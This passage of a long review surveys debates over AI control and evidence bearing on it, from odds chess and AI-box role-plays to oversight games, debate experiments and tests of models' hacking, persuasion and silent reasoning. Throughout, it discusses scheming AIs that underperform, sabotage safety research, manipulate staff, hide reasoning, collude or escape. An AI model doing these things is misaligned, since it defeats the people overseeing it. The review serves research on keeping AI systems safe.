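He called his overall worry pretty similar to Wentworth's, though he is more optimistic that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and that countermeasures will help. He now expects that when AIs first fully automate AI research, sloppy work that looks good will be a bigger obstacle than blatant cheating. He still worries about scheming, and would worry much more if AIs gained hidden reasoning or unreadable shared memory before that point, which he thinks is likely.

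Slop also threatens the later part of Redwood Research's plan. In Redwood's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt discussed what to do once AIs are too capable to control. One main strategy is to defer to them, letting them make the strategic decisions and do nearly all the work of building aligned successors. He thinks this is safest with AIs just above the minimum capability needed. The handover would depend on AIs doing well at open-ended, confusing work that people can't check, which is where he found them least reliable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) also denies that current alignment is good enough for automated researchers to take over, and lists dishonesty among the problems developers have not fully solved.

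Several commenters replied to Wentworth that this handover doesn't require the early AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence. They only have to help people build successors that are at least as trustworthy as human researchers and good enough to take over the work. This goal is easier, and people have more relevant experience to judge it by. But the successors would still have to work out how to align a superintelligence, without anyone able to check them.

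### What the controlled AIs would be for

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had raised some of these worries with Greenblatt in a 2024 dialogue, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. His first concern was that nobody had a concrete plan for using mildly superhuman AIs. He distrusted the idea that developers should build these AIs first and decide what to do with them later, when the developers would be in a better position. He thought OpenAI's plan for aligning superintelligence amounted to the same idea.

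Greenblatt agreed that developers should have a plan, and suggested several uses for controlled AIs. They could help people build AIs aligned well enough to trust with full power, or develop ways to control or align stronger ones. A company could also work with governments, using the economic and military advantages its AIs provide, to prevent anyone from building more powerful AIs for a long time. He also mentioned emulating human brains on computers and enhancing human intelligence biologically, but thought these would be very hard to speed up. He admitted that every route left some of the problem to future AIs.

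Habryka also feared that companies would use control mainly to get more capabilities research out of their AIs. Greenblatt accepted that this could make research on control harmful on balance, but he didn't think it was a reason for a company not to use control. In the later discussion of Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris said the same complaint applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Someone else suggested that control might help safety research more than capabilities research, because scheming AIs would be more inclined to sabotage safety research. A critic doubted this because a future superintelligence might destroy earlier AIs as readily as it would destroy people, so those AIs could have their own reasons to want alignment solved.

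The objection that felt most important to Habryka was that an AI might have abilities that it can use for its own ends but its developers can't draw out. He couldn't get language models to do other tasks with anything like the skill they show at predicting text. Greenblatt gave Redwood's usual answer, that testers only have to draw out as much ability as the AI can draw out of itself, but he conceded that a gap between the two could be pretty bad for wildly superhuman skills.

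They spent most of their time on whether developers could get good work from an AI that didn't want to give it. Habryka imagined himself in the AI's place, with hours to think, and thought he could easily underperform without being corrected. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that training would basically work, even on schemers with long hidden reasoning, given a fairly large set of perhaps 10,000 examples. But when he described training AIs this way to complete week-long tasks, he specified that the product would look good to people, which doesn't mean it would be good. Even if he is right about the training, it doesn't solve Wentworth's problem.

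Habryka had three further concerns:

- Training an AI after catching it in an escape attempt might mostly teach it to deceive better. Greenblatt was sceptical that this mattered much, because developers could train a monitor on the incident and leave the AI itself alone.
- Scheming AIs would have a reason to make people think less clearly, for instance by complaining that inspections violated their dignity and so dividing a company's staff. Greenblatt took this seriously, but thought that AIs would struggle to do it consistently if developers watched for it. He suggested planting messages that staff ought to report and checking that they did.
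- AIs might come to think in very different ways as they improved. Greenblatt agreed that this made it hard to be confident about control in advance.

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, stated the objection more briefly in October 2025 in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post mostly about chess games between people and a handicapped program. He mostly agreed with control's supporters about whether near-human AIs could escape, but he had two other reasons to doubt that control would work. First, he argued that people need a great deal of labour to tell good research from AI research trained to look good, so AIs won't greatly speed up work that is hard to verify. Second, he expected that when the AIs fail to solve the problem, developers will keep making them smarter and giving them more tools, even as the AIs look increasingly able to escape.

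The first reason limits how much AIs can help, however fast they are. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, but only one piece in five is sound. Reviewers then spend half as long on each sound result as people would have needed to produce it, so the AIs can at most double the pace. Redwood's thirtyfold speedup would require reviewers to spend no more than a thirtieth of the original time per sound result. They could achieve that where a program can check the work, but it looks very hard where experts disagree.

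Gillen's second reason is that slop would also make escape more likely. A developer whose controlled AIs produce disappointing research can wait, or it can build more capable AIs in the hope of better results. If it keeps building more capable ones, it will eventually build AIs that its safeguards can't contain. It could choose to wait, but only by accepting slower progress, which its rivals might not do.

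Gillen thought that existing evidence should let reasonable people settle both points, and was frustrated that they could so easily read it to fit different views. A commenter thought the disagreement was about whether people could solve alignment given controlled AIs, rather than about control itself, and that researchers who work on control might judge this differently from those who work on alignment.

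### Dividing researchers between control and alignment

If alignment and control compete for the same researchers, the field has to decide how many should work on each. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (October 2024), the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that many of his colleagues should move to control. He guessed that his readers should be split close to evenly between the two fields, and he put the chance that a reader working on alignment would do more good in control at about 45%.

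Others want to shift the balance much further towards alignment, with perhaps eight people working on it for every one on control. They compare how far extra work in each field extends the range of capability in which AIs are safe to use. On this account, control begins to matter when an unrestrained AI could take over the world. Because that is very hard to do, the AI must already be formidable, and each further improvement in control has to restrain an even stronger one. Alignment researchers face problems with training methods and data rather than an opponent that plans against them. An aligned AI would also try to do good research, while a controlled one might still produce poor work.

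Control's defenders think the danger starts with less capable AIs than this objection assumes. An AI far too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research or set up copies of itself that nobody monitors. Control would then make a difference earlier, while people were still deciding how to train the next AIs. Monitoring can also catch careless cheating by AIs that have no long-term plans, so it may reduce some kinds of slop. And when the danger arrives, researchers can run control experiments on the same AIs a company is using, in the setting where it uses them.

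The critics also worry that treating AIs as suspects could make them hostile. Future models will learn from text about how people treated earlier ones, and might act like prisoners trying to escape. Shlegeris told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that AIs which wanted only to take over would still be "glad to exist", since developers might have created different AIs instead. His answer covers AIs that are already badly misaligned, but doesn't address whether suspicion could make a cooperative AI misaligned. However, an AI whose aims changed that easily would probably cause its developers other problems first.

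Even some of control's defenders accept that alignment should have more people, perhaps three or four times as many. One reason they don't favor eight times as many is that AI companies already have commercial reasons to want well-behaved models and will pay for much of the near-term alignment work themselves. Greenblatt's experience suggests that these incentives are weakest for research that is hard to check, so outside alignment researchers could add the most there.

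## Experiments in which a weaker side holds the advantages

Redwood's case for control assumes that people with enough advantages can contain an AI that is cleverer than they are in some ways. Nobody can yet test this on the AIs Redwood has in mind. But contests in which the weaker side starts with an advantage give some idea of how much difference in ability an advantage can offset. Chess provides by far the most data.

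### Chess with missing pieces

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. An international master, one title below grandmaster, is typically rated about 2400, a strong grandmaster about 2600, and the best chess programs (called engines) about 3500.

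Chess players of very different strength can have a close game if the stronger one starts with pieces missing, which is called giving odds. A pawn is usually counted as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine.

In 2023 an amateur rated about 1100 played at various odds against Stockfish 14, an ordinary engine rated about 3550. In an even game, the rating formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million. With Stockfish missing its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the games split about evenly, so two bishops made up for nearly 2,450 rating points. The amateur needed about 50 games to win once with Stockfish missing a rook, and never won with it missing a knight.

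The amateur won simply by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points of material against 30. If the two sides exchange all their knights and bishops, 27 points remain against 18, and the amateur's lead grows from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps.

Stockfish turned out to be a weak opponent for this kind of game, so the result is less encouraging for the side with more material than it looked. An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so its search does little to favour moves that people find hard to answer. It has also had little training on positions with pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, from the open-source project Lc0, describes how the ordinary networks of its engine,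 Leela, played worse as more pieces were removed. With bishops missing, they seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

Volunteers on the Leela project first used a setting called contempt, which makes an engine expect weaker replies. They then trained a network specially for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the training games were at knight odds, against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network scored 14 wins, two draws and two losses at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Komodo, another top engine, had earlier scored three wins, eight draws and ten losses against grandmasters at the same odds and speed. By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 280 points above its opponent and Komodo about 120 below its opponents. If the grandmasters were equally strong, Leela performed about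 400 points better than Komodo.

Leela's play at queen odds also improved. The Lc0 project first estimated its rating at about 1800 on the website Lichess's scale for games of around 15 minutes a side. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Blitz favours the machine, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. Anyone who had used Stockfish to choose a safe handicap would have thought a queen was ample, and would have been badly wrong about Leela.

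A control test can go wrong in the same way if the attacker is generally capable but unprepared for this kind of contest. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone familiar with the project recalled that the odds network used to play worse when it searched more than about a thousand positions, because it would find refutations of its own best traps that a human opponent would often have missed.

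### Handicap, rating and thinking time

Jeremy Gillen compiled that post's data from Lichess games between people and LeelaPieceOdds, a version of Leela that offers 14 handicaps, ranging from playing without two knights to playing without its queen and both rooks. He sorted the results by handicap, the human's rating and the time limit. Leela always moves quickly, so a longer limit helps only the human. He later estimated Leela's rating at each handicap by fitting a curve to the results and finding the rating at which a human's chances were even.

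Gillen thinks these ratings are too high, perhaps by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. Players also tend to copy Leela's speed and so play worse than usual. One commenter admitted to resigning early because the games are unrated and Leela will always play again. Some groups of games were also small or odd. A single user who had played more than a thousand games caused a spike in one graph.

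Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports a stricter test, held on 29 November 2025. Nineteen people played at a chess club for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer. Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Its score of 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166 corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without the rook. People had to play almost perfectly to beat it. Every winner scored at least 97% for accuracy in an engine's analysis, while some players lost with 92%.

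From this event and earlier play, the Lc0 project estimates that a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. Only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds, and Leela won both, so the 2600 estimate rests mostly on other evidence. Playing without both knights was a much heavier handicap. Leela's performance rating in five such games was only 1743, though three were against children of 12 or 13 who were probably stronger than their ratings, and a computer crash turned one likely win into a draw. The project suspects that established adults would break even at a rating closer to 2000.

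Lc0 also thinks that cutting the human's starting time from 90 minutes to 45 raises the break-even rating by about 100 points. Putting these estimates into the Elo formula gives the human's expected score:

| Human's rating | Knight odds, 90 minutes | Rook odds, 90 minutes | Rook odds, 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| 2200 | 9% | 24% | 15% |
| 2400 | 24% | 50% | 36% |
| 2600 | 50% | 76% | 64% |

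The formula always produces a smooth curve, so the table can't prove that results change smoothly. But the underlying estimates do move by moderate amounts as the handicap, the player or the clock changes, and no rating marks a point where an extra rook suddenly becomes useless. The last column would look the same if the human kept the full 90 minutes and the engine improved by 100 points. A gain of that size is realistic. Kaufman, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, reports that a new network added about a hundred points at several handicaps within a few days in 2025. (Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the Leela bots on his home computers.)

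Thinking time has a large effect. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela's performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Some of that difference probably comes from the opponents, because Leela accepts early draws that weaker players are glad to take. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, about 490 points below its blitz result. That gap is close to the usual difference between human play in blitz and in slow chess.

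Knight odds show the same pattern. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, scored 12.5% in 16 blitz games against Leela, and that other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80. But *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won his match against Leela at the same odds in slow games.

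Even one extra second per move can help the weaker side. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. With about three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and Leela's performance dropped by more than a hundred points, though the players had also gained experience by then. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave a winner about 40% more time. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished with a positive score, 20 to 14, and he lost more than he won on his first day.

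Someone guarding a dangerous AI would need to do far better than break even. To score 99% by the Elo formula, a player needs to be about 800 points above the break-even rating. At rook odds that means a rating of 3200, which no human has. The alternative is a larger handicap. By Lc0's estimate, each further point of missing material lowers Leela's rating by roughly 70 points, so a 2400-rated player who breaks even at rook odds would need about 11 more points of material, slightly more than another queen. This overstates the requirement in one respect, because a draw would be good enough for the guard. In Jerusalem, people won or drew 13 of the 31 games at rook odds.

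### Where chess is a poor model of containment

Chess players have certainties that the people overseeing an AI lack. They can see the whole board, nothing outside it counts, and they know the other player is an opponent. Whether they are trying to foresee, recognize or block a plan, they can check a complete list of the opponent's possible next moves.

A comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* shows the value of that list. The commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He exchanged pieces until the game was nearly as containable as tic-tac-toe, with so few possible moves for Leela that he could make sure he was safe against each one. People who restrict what an AI can do are attempting something similar, but they also need the AI to do useful work, and they can't be sure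 that their list of its options is complete.

Repetition also helps both sides in ways that a real contest might not allow. Xiong could lose on his first day and return, but the people guarding an AI able to cause a catastrophe might not get a second chance. Leela's developers trained it on games against imitation humans and have watched its bots play more than a million games, while Redwood expects an AI under guard to have little chance to practise against its safeguards. The organisers also forbid the human to consult an engine, though even a mediocre one would probably beat Leela at queen odds. AI control depends on the guards having that kind of help from trusted models.

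Gillen thought odds chess might be a tiny analogue of containment, but he had other reasons for doubting control. He thought the games were more useful for people who believe that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. They are also useful for people who believe the opposite, since an extra queen was enough to beat Stockfish.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky's role-plays gave the weaker side a different advantage. One person played an AI in a box, and another played its gatekeeper, who could win just by refusing to let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The person playing the AI could not offer real bribes or make real threats, and had to get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily.

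Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in March and July 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Both let the AI out, though they would have received $10 and $20 respectively for keeping it in. According to Yudkowsky's 2002 email *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, the game with McFadzean lasted about four hours because a gatekeeper could choose to keep talking after the required two.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he suspected they did so more out of curiosity than out of a conviction that no AI could persuade them. Carl Shulman let him out, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. He then stopped, saying he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

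Gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games. If the five were a random sample of similar games, the true release rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came in the three expensive games, but this is weak evidence that money made gatekeepers firmer, because the defeats would fall that way 30% of the time even if money made no difference.

A player called Tuxedage had a similar record as the AI, with three wins and three losses. In two of the losses, the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if they had released him. Before those games, he put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while his opponents put them at 2% and less than 1%. By his own estimates, he had a 1.5% chance of losing both. But his opponents came away less confident, and one thought he might well have given in if he had not read Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games.

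Others have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is by a gatekeeper who released the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* is by someone who played the AI and failed to get out, against an opponent who found the game uninteresting. People are more likely to write up a game they found remarkable, so published accounts are a poor guide to how often gatekeepers give in.

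The results are hard to interpret because neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky imposed this secrecy so that people couldn't dismiss a result by claiming they would have answered differently. It also prevents anyone from judging how hard the gatekeepers were trying, or whether they lost to an argument that would work on a real guard. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who followed the first games, wondered what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they released the AI. He suggested that outsiders question them in public beforehand, an idea Yudkowsky liked.

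These games show that a person who has firmly decided to say no can still be persuaded to say yes. If ordinary people can sometimes do this in a few hours, a much more persuasive AI with months to work presumably could too. But the rules exclude most of what a control scheme would add. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and may not consult friends. One reader of the frustrated AI player's account said he would want to sleep on a real AI's proposal and ask some clever people about it. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer to what Redwood has in mind, but he left others to test them.

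### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Researchers can now run contests between AIs of different ability many times over and keep the transcripts. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors.) In each game, one language model played the Guard and another played Houdini, whose aim was to defeat the Guard's oversight. There were four games:

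- *Mafia*, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- *Debate*, in which a judge listens to two models argue for opposite answers.
- *Backdoor Code*, in which the Guard inspects programs for hidden faults.
- *Wargames*, a simulated story in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

The researchers had many pairs of models play each other and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off when no further improvement is possible. The results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern.

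General ability helped the two sides unequally. In *Debate* and *Wargames*, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In *Mafia*, they were better in both roles but improved faster as Guards. The worrying case was *Backdoor Code*, where stronger models improved more as Houdinis than as Guards.

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed when the model under guard was 400 general points ahead of the first Guard:

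| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| *Debate* | 51.7% |
| *Mafia* | 13.5% |
| *Backdoor Code* | 10.0% |
| *Wargames* | 9.4% |

A judge who picked answers by tossing a coin would score 50% in *Debate*, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the other three. Those three are low and fall further as the gap grows, but they reflect the design of the games as well as the gap. Houdini does well in *Wargames* at nearly every level of ability, so the Guard might still be in a bad position even if the gap closed completely. A designer can improve the Guard's chances by changing the rules.

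The estimates also cover oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, that model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. Stages help only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally able opponent. If it has none, and both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has an advantage worth 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller steps each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together.

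These percentages don't reliably forecast how often real AIs would escape. Engels and colleagues never observed chains of overseers, but calculated their success from single games, assuming that the stages are independent and the fitted lines continue. They instructed the models to be deceptive, and a model trained to deceive might do better. The faults in *Backdoor Code* were often obvious to humans, and another language model decided the winner of each *Wargames* game. The models also date from early 2025 or before, though the method could be repeated with newer ones.

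### Whether debate helps the weaker judge

Debate has attracted the most work since, in part because it lets the overseer use one strong model's abilities against another's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on people as well as models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, a setup called consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments with models in which a stronger consultant made matters worse, because judges agreed with it more often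 whether or not it was right.

An improvement of 16 percentage points is encouraging, but the people started below the 50% they would have got by guessing and finished only slightly above it. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people after the debate, too few to show that they did better than chance. Groups did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident votes counted for more.

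Weaker AI judges benefited from debate much less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Developers would like trusted models to do most of the checking in AI control, but those models may be worse than people at learning from a debate between more capable models.

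Results are better when a judge gets help with a particular answer that it can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming task or logic puzzle. A critic, also a strong model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

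The judge improved even when the critic was much more capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. Elasky and colleagues found that, for the judge to improve, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critics were also free to say what they thought. If the only models strong enough to be useful critics might be scheming, an overseer who relies on them also has to worry about collusion.

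With other ways of checking, the effect of the ability gap varies by task. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating it. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, and two stronger groups of judges did about 3% to 4% worse. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect another's errors. On a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they had learned facts that the first model hadn't. None of the models was trying to hide its errors, so the experiment measures how well weaker overseers catch unintentional mistakes.

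Unlike a chess player, an AI's overseer can also return the AI to an earlier state and ask a different question, and the AI will not remember the first attempt. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of how a weak verifier could use this power to check a strong model's work more efficiently. The theory depends on the verifier controlling the machine that runs the model.

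Companies have been slow to adopt these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although developers have begun to apply control techniques to AI agents at work.

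## Measurements of dangerous and useful skills in current models

How large a handicap an AI needs depends on how good it is at the relevant skills. In early 2024, Redwood had little evidence beyond impressions of GPT-4, and it assumed that AIs would not be much better at hacking and persuasion than at useful work. Researchers have since measured all three skills in much stronger models.

### Hacking

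The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

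Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence, so AISI built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed AISI's other simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

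The rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of 20 attempts between them, their scores would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But real progress in a long attack can look abrupt too. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes all 32 with probability p³². At 90% per step it would finish about 3% of the time, at 96.3% about 30%, and at 98.4% about 60%. Redwood's argument relies on capabilities rising in fairly small steps, but a small gain in reliability per step could turn a model that almost never takes over the network into one that usually does.

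AISI's network was an easy target, however. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, a model that made no mistakes would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, which are the kind a company practising control would be trying to run.

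OpenAI's evidence concerns harder targets. In August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the rating, the first it had given at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

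- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them at every level of severity, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known security flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are self-reported and come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get.

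Critical is an alarming level, but OpenAI defines it by how independently a model works and how many systems it can break into, while Redwood's "wildly superhuman" requires skill beyond the reach of a whole human team. Human specialists also find unknown flaws in browsers. OpenAI was passing Astra's two discoveries on to the people who maintain the software, which makes sense only if they can understand them. Neither set of results shows a skill beyond a good human team, though a test made of problems that people can solve is badly suited to finding one, because even a perfect score establishes only a minimum level of skill.

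Even hacking skill at the level of an ordinary expert weakens some safeguards. Developers who rely on a software barrier have to know every way around it, and Astra can find ways around well-protected software that the software's makers missed. Developers with such a model would have to rely less on software barriers and more on monitoring what it does.

The results fit Redwood's claim that hacking improves along with useful skills. In August, OpenAI reported large gains in both coding and cybersecurity. But the claim depends on developers not training models on hacking much more than on useful work, and we can't tell from a test score whether they did.

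### Persuasion

Persuasion was the harder case for Redwood in 2024, and the newer evidence on it is also less reassuring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

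The AIs moved people by about 13 points on average. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Their advantages | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | A small bonus for the best | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Practice and prizes of up to £1,000 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | A choice of topics, about eight hours of paid research, and the same prizes | 4.6 |
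| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations, and the same prizes | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AIs' average.

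In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by about 21 pence.

In short text conversations with strangers, AIs were more persuasive on average than any group of experts the researchers could recruit. But the skill does not look wildly superhuman, because the researchers traced most of it to the length and speed of the AIs' messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AIs wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AIs to human length and speed, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation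 fell from about 37 to 12.

Redwood makes an exception for AIs that are superhuman only in speed or quantity, reasoning that people may be able to evaluate each step, but the participants here could not. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So an AI can mislead someone by presenting more ordinary claims than the person has time to check, even if none of its arguments are beyond human understanding.

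Keepers could limit how much an AI writes to them. The experiment suggests that this would remove the AI's advantage over human experts, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A 50-word limit is also hard to apply to research, where the AI's reports are the product.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations had also disappeared. This would limit an AI trying to permanently change opinions within a company, but an AI trying to get a harmful action approved would only need the person to stay persuaded until they approved it.

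Still, these chats are very different from trying to talk a guard into something dangerous. The participants had no duty to resist, no colleagues to consult and little at stake. Greenblatt thought in 2024 that control could probably cope with an AI as manipulative as the most manipulative humans. The experiments place current models around that level in one setting, but they measure average shifts in opinion, so they don't resolve the commenter's worry about a single superhuman strategy in a single context.

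### Reasoning without written steps

To deceive its overseers, an AI also has to plan. Redwood guessed in 2024 that GPT-4, without writing out its reasoning, could do only as much thinking as a human does in a few seconds.

Greenblatt has since helped to measure this. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which he wrote with Ward, Gould and colleagues, gave 14 models questions from 43 sets of tests and prevented them from writing out any reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT) before they answered. The researchers estimated how long each question would take a person, then found the length at which each model succeeded half the time. For GPT-5.5, the best model tested, it was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. Another AI estimated some of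 the human times.

Three minutes may be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, or to choose among several visible options. Ward and colleagues think it is probably not enough to work out a complicated plan for gaining power or colluding with other copies. If the trend continues, the figure will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

Redwood thought that control could probably handle up to three months of hidden thinking on some tasks, and three minutes is well below that. Three months is about 500 working hours, or 10,000 times three minutes, so reaching it would take about 13 more doublings. That would take nearly 14 years at the central rate and about six at the fastest plausible rate.

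However, the measurement is a minimum, because models may do better if testers find better ways to draw out the skill, and a model could learn to hide reasoning inside text that looks innocent. Most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out, so monitors can still read much of the thinking behind hard tasks, even though models can do a growing amount silently. That could change quickly if developers adopt designs in which models reason at length internally, and an extrapolation from 14 existing models can't be used to predict what a new design could do. Redwood Research warns that some such designs could make reasoning much harder to monitor, and wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

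### How much AIs speed up research

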